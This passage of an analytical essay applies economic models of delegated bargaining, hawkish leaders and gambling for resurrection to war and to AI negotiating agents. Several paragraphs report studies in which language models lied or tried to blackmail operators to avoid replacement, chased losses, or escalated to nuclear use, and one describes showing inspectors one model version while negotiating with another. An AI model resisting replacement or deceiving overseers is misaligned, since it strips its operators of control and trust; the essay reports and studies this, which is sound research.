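Jackson and Morelli illustrate this with uncertain spoils. Suppose country 1 picks its leader first, and country 2 then picks an unbiased one. Nobody knows then whether the winner of a war would take 40 or 60 per cent of the loser's wealth, but the leaders find out before they bargain. If the spoils are 40 per cent, a leader with a bias of 2 gets 5 from country 2, and a leader with a bias of 3 gets 10. If they are 60 per cent, war is more tempting to both. To stay at peace, the leader with a bias of 2 now needs 10, which country 2 will pay, but the leader with a bias of 3 needs about 16.7, which it will not pay, so she goes to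 war.

Suppose the smaller spoils have a probability of 0.9. The milder hawk earns country 1 an average of 5.5. The tougher one earns an average of 8, even though one time in ten she starts a war in which the citizens lose 10, so they do better with her. With these payoffs, they prefer the milder hawk once the probability of the smaller spoils falls below 0.8, and then there is no war. The risk of war is therefore highest, at just under 20 per cent, when that probability is just above 0.8.

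When this war breaks out, both leaders know the spoils and the odds, and a treaty between them would be enforceable. The earlier choice of leader causes the war. If countries could not make payments to each other, citizens would always want an unbiased leader, because she would fight only when they would. Jackson and Morelli conclude that enforceable treaties may indirectly cause war by making it worthwhile to choose a hawk.

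There is little historical evidence for the whole chain, from choosing a hawkish leader to winning concessions. Jackson and Morelli cite concessions such as Sweden's supply of iron and logistical support to Germany in the Second World War, and the exchange of land for peace between Israel and Egypt in 1979. These cases show that states make concessions to keep the peace, but not that anyone chose a leader in order to extract them. Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether a party used such a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. A country may also have a hawkish leader simply because its voters are hawkish.

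### Hidden contracts and replaceable agents

A hawkish agent wins better terms only if the other side knows that she is hawkish. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that a contract between principal and agent cannot commit the agent when the other side cannot see it, provided two conditions hold. The first is that everyone knows some contract would solve the ordinary problems of getting the agent to do the job, and the second is that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

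The table of biases shows why. If country 2 cannot observe the bias of country 1's leader, it must make the same offer whether or not she is a hawk. If it offers 5, a hawk and an unbiased leader will both accept. If it offers nothing, the unbiased leader stays at peace while the hawk starts a war that costs her country 10. Whatever the offer, country 1's citizens do no better with the hawk and may do much worse.

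Katz himself gives the first of two replies, which is that his conditions typically fail. Terms that a principal adopts only to motivate an agent or to share risk can then commit the agent as a side effect. For instance, an army may try to make its officers work harder by promoting those who win battles. An enemy who knows of this custom can expect the officers to be aggressive, even without seeing their contracts.

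The second reply is that the expectation of a hawk can sustain itself. If country 2 believes that it faces a hawk and offers 5, the hawk accepts, so her citizens lose nothing by having her and have no reason to replace her. If the leader were unbiased, the same offer would have rested on an empty threat. This equilibrium is fragile, though, because even a small chance that country 2 will offer less than 5 makes an unbiased leader the better choice.

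Openly choosing a hawk does not help if the principal can undo the choice. If citizens could dismiss their hawk as soon as her demand failed, country 2 would refuse to pay and wait for her milder successor. Country 2 would also refuse if it suspected that she had secret orders to accept any offer. Fixed terms of office help to make a hawk credible, and so can a legislature that must approve any deal. The deal also has to outlast the leader who makes it. Jackson and Morelli assume that leaders, or at least their incentives, stay the same over time. They acknowledge that a new leader may not honour old agreements, although a country's concern for its reputation can help.

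The other side might also pay off the agent. In the house example, Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet. Jackson and Morelli leave direct payments to foreign leaders for future study, but their model implies that such payments could be small. A leader who holds a tenth of her country's wealth and would take a fifth of the spoils expects a net gain of only 1 from war, so a private payment of 1 would keep her at peace. A payment of 5 to her country would also work, but only because her share of it is 1. Country 2 therefore saves 4 by bribing her, and the citizens who chose her for her toughness get nothing.

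Choosing a hawk can lead to war if the choice is too hard to reverse. Schelling imagined two parties who bargain by letter, each bound by its offer from the moment of signing. Both may sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives, and then no deal is possible. Two countries that have both picked hawks are in the same position. They might avoid war if either could quickly replace its leader, but a hawk who can be quickly replaced is little use as a bargaining agent.

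### AI agents as delegates

A software agent's preferences could be easier to observe than a politician's. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, suggests that an AI might make credible commitments by deploying subagents that must follow auditable instructions. An opponent who could read the instructions and verify that they are in force would not have to guess whether the agent is tough, so Katz's objection would no longer apply.

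But auditing takes time. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, and both may do so before either can verify what the other has done. This is Schelling's problem of the crossed letters, and faster communication solves it only if verification is faster than commitment. If the first to commit gets better terms, both sides also have a reason to hurry.

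If a government negotiates through a publicly available model, its opponent can run the same model privately and try thousands of offers on it. The opponent would discover whether the model concedes easily, which gives the government a reason to choose a tougher one. But the opponent learns little from its copy if the agent's behaviour depends on a hidden prompt, meaning instructions from the government that the opponent cannot read. The government could also show inspectors one version and negotiate with another. Katz's argument then applies in full again, and a government that secretly instructs its agent to be tough gains no concessions and risks a fight with an opponent who expected a milder agent.

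An AI negotiator is also much easier to replace than a president. A government can substitute a milder model or rewrite a prompt in minutes, so an opponent has good reason to call the bluff of a hawkish AI. To make its toughness credible, the government would have to give up this freedom, for example by using a system that accepts no new instructions until the talks end. A government can also lose this freedom unintentionally, as when an autonomous submarine is out of radio contact. Schelling observed that a party who cannot receive messages may have an advantage, since nobody can deter it by announcing a commitment of their own. The submarine would have that advantage, but its government could not recall it if the opponent turned out to be equally committed.

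*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies firms in a supply chain that delegate bargaining to language models. It treats the model's capability, provider and prompt as three separate choices for the firm. The core experiment has 16 conditions, which combine a buyer with high or low demand, either party proposing first and four settings for how patient the parties are. The agents receive all the parameters of the game but not the equilibrium strategy, and the researchers compare the timing of deals, the form of contract and the division of the surplus with a known equilibrium. They caution that the division reflects the prompts, which differ by role, and does not measure a model's inherent bargaining bias. If that is right, an opponent who knows only which model it faces cannot be sure how hard that model will bargain.

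In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people each played three multi-party bargaining games, with a different kind of AI assistance in each game and in varying order. An adviser proposed moves for the person to accept or reject, a coach criticised the person's own proposed moves, and a delegate decided while the person watched. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer versions have since overtaken. Only the delegate could commit its user in Schelling's sense. A person with an adviser or a coach can still accept an offer that the AI would refuse, so however tough the AI is, the other players can hope to deal with its user. A direct test of strategic delegation would also vary whether the other players can read the delegate's instructions. The study doesn't include that comparison, so it can't establish whether a visibly hawkish AI wins concessions.

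### Making a clash between agents harmless

If both principals have chosen tough agents, they might still agree to limit the damage when the agents fail to reach a deal. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for instructions that leave no principal worse off than before, however the agents would have bargained. They call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement*, where "safe" means that it does not depend on a forecast of the agents' behaviour.

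In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to handle the dispute. A commission can send an army to claim the desert, or yield it and use the army only for defence. If both claim it, they fight a devastating war. Either country could also do without an army and send only its leader to make a claim. But an armed country can invade an unarmed one, with a payoff of 5 for the invader and −5 for the country invaded, so neither will disarm alone.

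The two parliaments now agree on new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and each must treat a clash between two unarmed claims as if it were as bad as war.

| The commissions' choices | Value to the countries with armies | Value the commissions must assign without armies | Value to the countries without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3 each | −3 each | 1 each |
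| One claims, the other yields | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both yield | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. A commission that would have yielded to the other's army now yields to the other's leader. But if both claim the desert, the countries get 1 each instead of −3. The parliaments do not need to know how often this would happen. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an equilibrium in which each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time. Under the original instructions, war would then occur in one case in 16, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

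Like citizens who choose a hawk, the parliaments give their agents preferences that differ from their own. In this case, the difference prevents the war while preserving each side's bargaining position.

The result requires the commissions to ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and to play two games with the same structure in the same way. The instructions must also be public, binding and conditional on each other, because a country that disarmed unconditionally would invite invasion. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores commitments that others can verify only afterwards, but still assumes that agents play games with the same structure in the same way.

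Another version changes the outcome only if the agents' bargaining fails. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) consider computer programs that act for each player and can respond to one another. If the programs would otherwise end in a wasteful clash, they switch to an outcome that is better for both, a step known as renegotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of AIs that agree to abide by the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. It also notes that existing results assume the parties commit independently and can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. The second assumption is demanding because it requires checking what an agent would have done in situations that never arose.

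If clashes become harmless, principals have less reason to avoid them. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Suppose the two countries choosing between biases of 1 and 2 know that an arrangement will turn any clash between hawks into a harmless draw, worth 0 to each. A hawk is then the better choice against any opponent. She gets 5 against an unbiased leader and 0 against another hawk, while an unbiased leader gets 0 and −5 against the same opponents. Both countries therefore always choose hawks, and only the arrangement prevents war. If it failed 30 per cent of the time and the countries then fought, they would still both choose hawks, and war would break out 30 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent without the arrangement.

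One remedy that the Center on Long-Term Risk considers is for each agent to make the same demands as it would if its opponent had refused to take part. Another is to keep the penalty for a clash but prevent the fighting. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) suggest bringing in an outside investor to do this. Under their scheme, the same two countries would each write down a choice of leader without appointing anyone. If both wrote down a hawk, they would stay at peace but each pay the investor 10, as much as they would have lost in a war. Otherwise they would make the payments in the table of biases. An investor who expected two hawks a quarter of the time would pay up to 5 in advance for this promise. Each country would then receive up to 2.5, enough to offset exactly what it expected to lose by choosing at random. Because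 each country still loses 10 if both choose hawks, neither has a new reason to pick one.

The scheme needs an authority that can make both countries pay large sums even though no war took place, and an investor who cannot influence the countries' choices. If there are several possible improvements, the countries must also agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested different kinds of improvement on randomly generated games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Letting the players pay each other made improvements much more common and more valuable. But it also tended to make choosing among them a harder bargaining problem, because payments let one player claim more of the gain at the other's expense.

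## Leaders and agents who gamble because they face removal

Citizens who can remove their leader have some protection against one who would go to war for private gain. But the threat of removal can also keep a leader fighting a war she ought to end. If she would lose her post after even a modest defeat, a far larger defeat would leave her little worse off, and only victory would let her keep the post. Starting or prolonging a fight for this reason, when it is bad for the principal, is called *gambling for resurrection*.

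### Why citizens judge a war by its result

A head of state considering a foreign intervention usually knows much more than the public about its chances of success. The public may also be unsure whether she is adventurous or timid. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, modelled this situation and asked how a constituency could deter leaders who are too aggressive or too passive. When a war goes badly, voters cannot tell a reckless decision from a sensible one that met with bad luck, so they have to decide whether to keep the leader based on how the war turned out, not on whether it was a good idea when she started it.

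Dismissing every leader whose war fails is a crude rule, but it does deter leaders from intervening for private benefit. Suppose an intervention would gain the country 20 if it succeeded and lose it 20 if it failed, and the leader knows it has only a 30 per cent chance of success. The country would lose 8 on average, but the leader would get a private benefit from intervening that is worth half as much to her as her office. If voters never dismissed leaders over failed wars, she would intervene. If they always did, she would stay out, because the 70 per cent chance of losing office would outweigh the benefit.

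Downs and Rocke also identify two drawbacks of the rule. Voters sometimes remove an effective leader who did nothing wrong, and a well-meaning leader can lose office after making the best decision in a difficult case. If the same intervention had a 70 per cent chance of success, the country would expect to gain 8 from it, but a leader who ordered it would still have a 30 per cent chance of dismissal. A leader who valued her office highly enough would refuse to intervene.

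Suppose a war is already going badly. If the leader settles, the country would lose 10 and voters would dismiss her. If she fights on, there is a 20 per cent chance of victory, which would gain the country 30 and save her post, and an 80 per cent chance of defeat, which would lose the country 50. The country's expected loss is 10 from settling and 34 from fighting. But a leader who cares only about her post will fight, even if defeat would lose the country 500, because fighting gives her a 20 per cent chance of keeping her post and settling gives her none.

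A leader who also cares about her country may gamble too. Fighting on increases the country's average loss by 24 points and gives her an extra 0.2 of the value of office, so she fights on if she values office more than avoiding 120 points of national loss. Voters who knew the odds would stop the war. Downs and Rocke call the effect paradoxical because the threat of removal deters leaders from entering bad wars but also leads them to continue wars that a well-informed public would end.

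### Paying a leader to stop, or punishing her for disaster

One way to change the leader's mind is an *exit guarantee*, a reward that she receives only if she settles, such as a pension, immunity from prosecution or a safe home abroad. In the example, she expects 0.2 of the value of office from fighting on, so she settles if the guarantee is worth more than that. Alternatively, the country could punish her for a disaster with something worse than dismissal. If the punishment is as bad for her as losing 0.25 of the value of office, her expected loss is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2, which cancels her expected gain from fighting. Any harsher punishment makes her settle.

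These figures are right only for a war with a 20 per cent chance of success. The country does better by fighting on whenever the chance is above 50 per cent, but a leader with a guarantee of 0.2 will fight on whenever it is above 20 per cent, so she would still gamble at 30 or 40 per cent. For her to choose as the country would whatever the odds, the guarantee has to be worth half as much to her as office, or the punishment has to be as bad for her as office is good. Voters can't be sure of setting the right amount, because they don't know how much she values office. If the guarantee were worth 0.7, she would abandon a war she had a 60 per cent chance of winning.

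A guarantee also makes it safer for a leader to start a war. The adventurous leader in the first example stayed out because she faced a 70 per cent chance of losing everything that office was worth to her. If she could settle a failing war and keep half of that value, her expected loss would fall to 0.35, and a private benefit of 0.5 would be enough to make her intervene. A guarantee of 0.2 would leave her expected loss at 0.56, which would still narrowly deter her. As with any later reward for keeping the peace, she would also have to trust the voters to honour the guarantee.

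Voters are more likely to carry out a threat to punish disaster, because they will be angry when one happens. But they will also punish leaders who fought a war worth fighting and were unlucky, so cautious leaders will avoid such wars. Severe punishment also moves the point at which a leader has nothing left to lose. Once disaster is nearly certain, she has even more reason to prolong the war in the hope of escaping the penalty.

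### When small defeats are as dangerous as large ones

Punishment deters gambling only if it is harsher after a large defeat than after a small one. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans used this idea to explain why wars drag on. Leaders of democracies often lose office after a modest defeat but seldom go to prison for it. Dictators with strong control at home can survive a modest defeat and need to fear only a disastrous one. Goemans argued that the most dangerous regimes lie in between. Their rulers exclude much of the population from power but cannot fully repress it, so any defeat, small or large, may lead to exile, prison or death.

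The table applies different rules to the losing war with a 20 per cent chance of success. It sets the value of office at 1.

| What a loss does to the leader | Value of settling | Value of fighting on | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss costs her office | 0 | 0.2 | Fights |
| Any loss costs her office, but she receives 0.25 for settling | 0.25 | 0.2 | Settles |
| Any loss costs her office, and disaster costs a further 0.3 | 0 | −0.04 | Settles |
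| Any loss costs her office and a further 1 | −1 | −0.6 | Fights |
| A small loss costs nothing; disaster costs office and a further 1 | 1 | −0.6 | Settles |

The fourth row shows Goemans's middle group, for whom fighting on is better than settling by 0.4, compared with 0.2 when dismissal is the only penalty. Punishing every loser harshly therefore makes gambling more attractive.

Chiozza and Goemans (2011) apply similar reasoning to the decision to start a conflict. They argue that leaders who expect a coup or revolution have much to gain from international conflict and little to lose, while the reverse is true of leaders who expect to leave office in a regular way, for instance through an election. Suppose a leader values staying in office at 1, peaceful retirement at 0.5 and violent removal at −1, and that war has a 20 per cent chance of keeping a leader in office. A leader who is otherwise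 sure to fall in a coup gets −1 from peace and −0.6 from war. A leader who is otherwise sure to lose an election gets 0.5 from peace, but only 0.2 from war if defeat would deprive her of her retirement and leave her with 0.

But if she could retire on the same terms after a disastrous war, fighting would be worth 0.6 to her, and she would gamble as well. A comfortable retirement therefore keeps a leader peaceful only if losing a war would put it at risk.

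### Gambling when everyone knows the odds

In Downs and Rocke's model, voters judge leaders by results because they lack information. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders can gamble even when nobody has private information, so better information would not always prevent gambling.

In their model, two countries are in dispute, and each leader cares only about staying in power. Each country has a *selectorate*, meaning everyone with a formal say in choosing its leader. Members are more likely to support the leader the larger their country's share of whatever is at stake, and she keeps her post if more than half support her. If the selectorate has 200 members and the probability that each supports her equals the country's share, her chance of winning a majority is well under 1 per cent with a share of 0.4, about a half with 0.5, and over 99 per cent with 0.6.

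A leader who expects 0.4 therefore gains a great deal from taking risks. A strategy with a two-thirds chance of 0.6 and a one-third chance of nothing still averages 0.4, but it raises her chance of staying in office from almost zero to about two thirds. A leader who already expects 0.6 has strong reason to avoid risk. Fearon doubted that leaders who enjoy risk are common, but Goemans and Fey point out that he meant leaders who enjoy it whatever their position. The leaders in their model seek risk only when they are losing, because of the rule that determines whether they keep their jobs.

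The opponent could offer a settlement generous enough to save the losing leader, but whether it will depends on how much each leader needs. Suppose country A is winning and expects a share of 0.8, and its leader needs at least half to survive. If B's leader needs two thirds, her best gamble gives her a 30 per cent chance of getting exactly that and a 70 per cent chance of getting nothing. A would have to offer nearly two thirds to dissuade her, and then A's leader would fall. He prefers to let her gamble, which leaves him a 70 per cent chance of survival. If B's leader needs only 0.4, A can offer her that and keep 0.6, and both leaders survive.

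In the first case, the shares the two leaders need to survive add up to more than the whole, so no settlement can save both. Goemans and Fey prove a general version for large selectorates. When the winning side makes the offer, the losing leader gambles if her selectorate cares more about the outcome than the winning leader's does, and otherwise the two sides settle. When the losing side makes the offer, its leader always gambles, because the winning leader is safe and would refuse any terms that gave the losing leader more than the expected result of the war.

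Voters would be better off if they could promise not to punish leaders who inherit a bad position. But after a bad result, voters have no reason to keep that promise. This is a commitment problem between a leader and her own people, and a treaty between the two countries does not solve it.

### Germany's submarine decision of January 1917

Goemans and Fey illustrate their model with Germany's decision during the First World War to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships without warning. On 18 December 1916, US President Woodrow Wilson asked the warring powers to state their peace terms. The next day, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded restitution, reparation and guarantees, and blamed the war on the arrogance of the "Prussian military caste", which Britain wanted removed. British leaders knew Germany would refuse. On 9 January 1917, Germany's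 leaders chose the submarine campaign, although they knew it would probably bring the United States into the war.

By then Germany's rulers were pessimistic about winning with the army alone. General Ludendorff later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war lasted. The rulers also believed that a disappointing peace would bring down the monarchy. The Socialists had become the largest party in parliament before the war, and the ruling groups refused to appease them with political reform. They hoped instead to reward the population with conquered land, and to make the enemy pay for the war so they could avoid raising taxes. Britain's leaders, by contrast, could reward the working class with the vote, as they did in 1918, and they were confident of eventual victory. Britain's terms required Germany's rulers to give up the power they were fighting to keep, which was the opposite of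 an exit guarantee.

The evidence that Germany's rulers feared revolution is strong, but the decision has other possible explanations. The head of the naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, had predicted in December that submarines would force Britain to make peace within about five months, before American troops could matter much. Leaders who believed him could have thought the campaign a good bet for Germany as well as for themselves. Their pessimism about the land war fits this explanation equally well. The decision also involved several people with different interests. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had the most political responsibility for the peace, yet he had resisted the campaign for months while military commanders pressed for it.

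Britain's refusal to offer milder terms also does not show that its leaders were thinking mainly of their own positions. They may have believed that a Germany under the same rulers would attack again, which would be an ordinary commitment problem. Goemans and Fey argue that commitment problems explain very poorly why the United States entered the war, but Lloyd George's demand for guarantees suggests that such problems mattered to Britain. Goemans and Fey claim only to show that their mechanism operated in one important case.

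### Diversionary war and the statistical evidence

Researchers often discuss gambling for resurrection together with *diversionary war*, in which a leader uses a foreign conflict to distract the public from trouble at home or to rally support. Goemans and Fey even call their own model one of diversionary war. But the two motives predict different behaviour. A leader who wants a diversion benefits as soon as the crisis begins, and may be satisfied with a short one that ends in a draw. In the bargaining range, the rally is part of her private benefit from war. A leader who gambles for resurrection gets nothing from fighting unless she wins, so she will reject a draw and prolong the war. Her trouble can also come entirely from abroad, as when a popular leader faces ruin because a war has gone wrong.

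Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, find flaws in the methods of most of the many statistical studies of diversionary war. The theory is about leaders who want to stay in power, yet most studies use countries, or countries in a given year, as their units. If an unpopular president loses office in March and her secure successor starts a war in June, a dataset organised by country and year records domestic trouble and war in the same year, even though the leader who started the war was not at risk. Almost no studies allowed for influence in both directions, although fighting may raise a leader's risk of losing office as well as result from it.

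Chiozza and Goemans's later work uses individual leaders as the unit of analysis and treats regular and forcible loss of office as separate risks. Its statistical results support the claim that fear of violent removal makes leaders more likely to start conflicts. Selection is still a problem, because fear of a coup is not randomly distributed among leaders. A country with rebellious officers may also have hostile neighbours or a civil war that spills over its borders, and these can cause international conflict whatever the leader wants. Researchers cannot observe a leader's fear directly, so they infer it from conditions like these.

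The behaviour of other countries also affects which crises enter the data. If a neighbour knows that a leader needs a foreign victory, it may avoid giving her an excuse to fight, or offer her a settlement that keeps her in office. Some of the leaders with the strongest motive to fight would then never appear in a list of wars. Other neighbours may see a leader threatened by a coup as weak and attack her country. A simple comparison of secure and insecure leaders mixes these effects, and it isn't clear whether it would overstate or understate how much insecurity makes leaders willing to fight.

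### AI agents that cannot lose more than they have

An AI agent can gamble in the same way without fearing removal if its rewards stop when it fails and somebody else bears the rest of the loss. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose designer tells it to maximise its total reward over a fixed number of rounds. The agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and it must stop if the budget reaches zero. With a budget of b, it cannot lose more than b, so it counts any larger loss as −b. Economists call this protection *limited liability*.

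In their example, an AI assistant that measures success by the user's satisfaction can ask the user for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. Asking for detail always gains 1. A moderate answer has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, so it gains 7 on average. An extremely detailed answer has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, so it gains 4.5 on average. But if the budget is 10 and one round remains, the assistant counts both possible losses as 10. The averages then become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extremely detailed one, so the assistant gives the extremely detailed answer.

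The same constraint can make an agent too cautious when it has many rounds ahead. Suppose an agent with a budget of 10 has 20 rounds left and can earn 1 safely in each. In this round only, it can instead take a bet with an even chance of gaining 25 or losing 10, and losing would end the run. The bet is worth 7.5 on average. But the agent also counts the 19 it would earn in later rounds if it survived, so it values the bet at 17 and the safe option at 20, and it declines. A principal who could freely replace the agent would want it to accept, since the replacement would earn the same 19. In the final round, the agent would have no later earnings to lose, so it would accept the bet even if its principal would lose 100 when the bet failed.

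Jarne Ornia and colleagues express this trade-off as two parts of the agent's expected value. Limited liability encourages risk in the current round, while rewards that depend on surviving encourage caution. Their model does not assume that the agent likes risk or wants to survive. An AI directing forces in the field could face similar incentives if its operators shut it down after a certain level of losses and its objective ignores anything after that. It might avoid a sensible attack early in a campaign and launch a reckless one when its losses approach the limit.

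The two distortions need different corrections. If the assistant counts losses in full, it prefers the moderate answer, by 7 to 4.5. The overcautious agent already counts its possible loss of 10 in full, so it would instead have to count what its replacement would earn, which would raise the value of the bet to 26.5. Both corrections assume that the agent calculates expected rewards accurately, and a language model may behave quite differently.

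### Language models under pressure

In tests set in fictional offices, some language models have lied or tried to blackmail the person responsible after learning that their operators intended to replace them. The test designers had often closed off gentler ways to object. This is evidence that some models will act against their operators to avoid replacement, but it does not show whether a model would make a bad bet with its principal's resources for that reason, as a gambling leader would. To find out, researchers would have to offer the same bet to models that expect to be replaced after a small loss and to models that do not.

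Such a test would also need to allow for a tendency to chase losses even without a threat. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), six language models each started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30 per cent of the time, for an average loss of a tenth of each bet. They could stop at any time. Each model went bankrupt in about 3 per cent of games or fewer when every bet was $10, but in 5 to 72 per cent, depending on the model, when it could bet between $5 and $100.

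A follow-up experiment with one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, suggests why. It went bankrupt in 5 per cent of games when it chose its stake once, up to a limit of $70, and in 85 per cent when it could choose again every round. When it could not change its stake, it usually stopped after the first loss. Lee and colleagues conclude that the freedom to change the bet after losing leads to bankruptcy. The comparison is less clean in their repeat of the experiment, because the model declined to bet in many of the fixed-stake games. All six models are also old, and most are small. Still, a model that continued a losing war might be chasing losses in this way. If so, an exit guarantee would have no effect on it.

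*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models in a setting much closer to war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The models gave orders themselves rather than recommending them to a human leader. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that the models did not see, with 0 for a return to the starting position, 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for full nuclear war.

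Twelve of the games had a deadline, and GPT-5.2 escalated much further in them. Its median peak escalation was 900, compared with 175 in games without a deadline. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and lost all four without one. In one deadline game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

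This looks like gambling for resurrection, since a player that is losing as time runs out has little to gain from restraint. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Payne acknowledges this but argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make deadlines the more likely cause. Claude did not show the same change, as its peak escalation was typically about 850 with or without a deadline. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

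GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war, although two of its games ended in one. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more escalatory one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (scored at 950) in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other, and the accident rule raised both to full nuclear war (1,000). Payne's footnotes sometimes describe full war as GPT-5.2's choice, but his main text attributes both cases to the accident rule. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2's own choices were still extreme, since an expanded nuclear campaign is itself a smaller nuclear war.

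No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which they chose in 6.9 per cent of cases. Payne suggests that training may make models better at escalating than at giving in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

This behaviour probably does not reveal an agency problem. Gambling for resurrection requires a principal who would be better off if the agent stopped, but in these games the leader and the state win or lose together, and no citizens are scored separately who would prefer a small defeat to a nuclear war. Every game also produced a winner and a loser. A model that treats a narrow loss and annihilation as the same result has the incentives of a leader whom any defeat will remove, but those incentives come from how the game counts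 defeats. A human player who wanted only to win might escalate for the same reason.

Researchers could test for an agency problem by varying what happens to the leader while keeping the consequences for the state the same. In one version, the leader would lose office for making a concession, and in another she would keep it. If a model playing the leader conceded more often when her office was safe, that would be evidence that it was putting the leader's position ahead of the country's interests. But the model may be imitating the leader's motives, and it might behave differently if it faced replacement itself.

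## How many supporters a leader must satisfy, and how AI changes the number

A president may need millions of votes to stay in office, while a military dictator may need the support of only a dozen generals. These leaders have to offer their supporters different things, and *selectorate theory* holds that this affects which wars they fight and how hard they fight them. If AI systems can do the work of people whose cooperation leaders now need, they may change how many supporters a leader needs.

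### Private rewards, public goods and loyalty

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, describe political systems with two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, the smallest group within the selectorate whose support keeps her in office. Democracies have a large S and a large W. For example, a party in a two-party parliamentary system can govern with just over half the votes in just over half the constituencies, or about a quarter of all votes. Monarchies and juntas have a small S and a small W. Dictatorships that hold rigged elections have a small W but a large S, because any citizen has some chance of rising to political influence (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001).

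A leader can spend her budget on private goods, such as bribes and state monopolies, which go only to her supporters, or on public goods, such as security and the rule of law, which benefit everyone. She keeps whatever she doesn't spend. Suppose a budget of 100 buys either private rewards or a public good worth 1 to every citizen. If W, the number of supporters she must satisfy, is 10, she can give each of them 10 in private rewards, which they prefer to the public good. Once W exceeds 100, each supporter's share is worth less than 1, and they prefer the public good. Real policies usually mix the two. National defence protects everyone, for example, but a government can award the contracts to its supporters.

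S affects how much supporters risk by changing sides. A challenger can promise rewards to those who help him into power, but he may drop them afterwards for people he prefers. In the model, a supporter's chance of a place in the challenger's lasting coalition is W/S.

As a rough example, suppose W is 10 and supporters look ten years ahead. A challenger offers them the whole budget in his first year, which comes to 10 each. After that, he chooses his ten supporters afresh from the selectorate and pays them what the old leader paid. If the old leader pays each supporter g a year, staying loyal is worth 10g to a supporter, and defecting is worth 10 + 9 × (W/S) × g.

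| Selectorate S | W/S | Least the leader must pay each supporter per year | Left over for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 90 |

Supporters who are easy to replace stay loyal for about a tenth of what they could otherwise demand. A leader therefore does best with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, and has a reason to move her country towards that arrangement.

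### From coalition size to war

*An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) applies this reasoning to war and argues that leaders with large coalitions put more resources into a war once they are in it. Suppose that spending the budget of 100 on the army would raise the chance of victory by 0.3, and victory is worth 10 to every citizen. The spending is then worth 3 to each supporter. If the coalition has 10 members, they would rather split the money, because each would get 10. If it has 1,000 members, each would get only 0.1, so they would rather have the better chance of winning.

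Leaders with large coalitions should also choose their wars more carefully, because they are more likely to lose office if they are defeated. A voter who receives 0.1 in private rewards loses almost nothing by voting against a president who has lost a war. A dictator's supporter who receives 10 a year has far more to lose, and would probably get nothing from the dictator's successor if W/S is 0.01. The dictator can therefore survive a defeat that would remove the president from office, and can risk war at worse odds.

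Spoils widen the difference between small and large coalitions. Suppose a war has a 20 per cent chance of capturing loot worth 200 and costs every citizen 2. Ten supporters who divide the loot expect 4 each, so they want the war, while a thousand supporters expect only 0.04 each and don't. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, a small coalition has a high political bias, because it takes the spoils but shares the costs with the whole population.

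If each of two democracies knows that the other would fight hard, and each attacks only when it expects to win, they will seldom fight each other. But a democracy may still attack a weak country if it expects an easy victory. A small coalition is also not enough to cause a war if treaties are enforceable. The ten supporters in the example expect a net gain of only 20 between them. Their target expects to lose 40 in loot alone, so it could pay them not to attack and still lose less than it would in a war.

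### What the tests found

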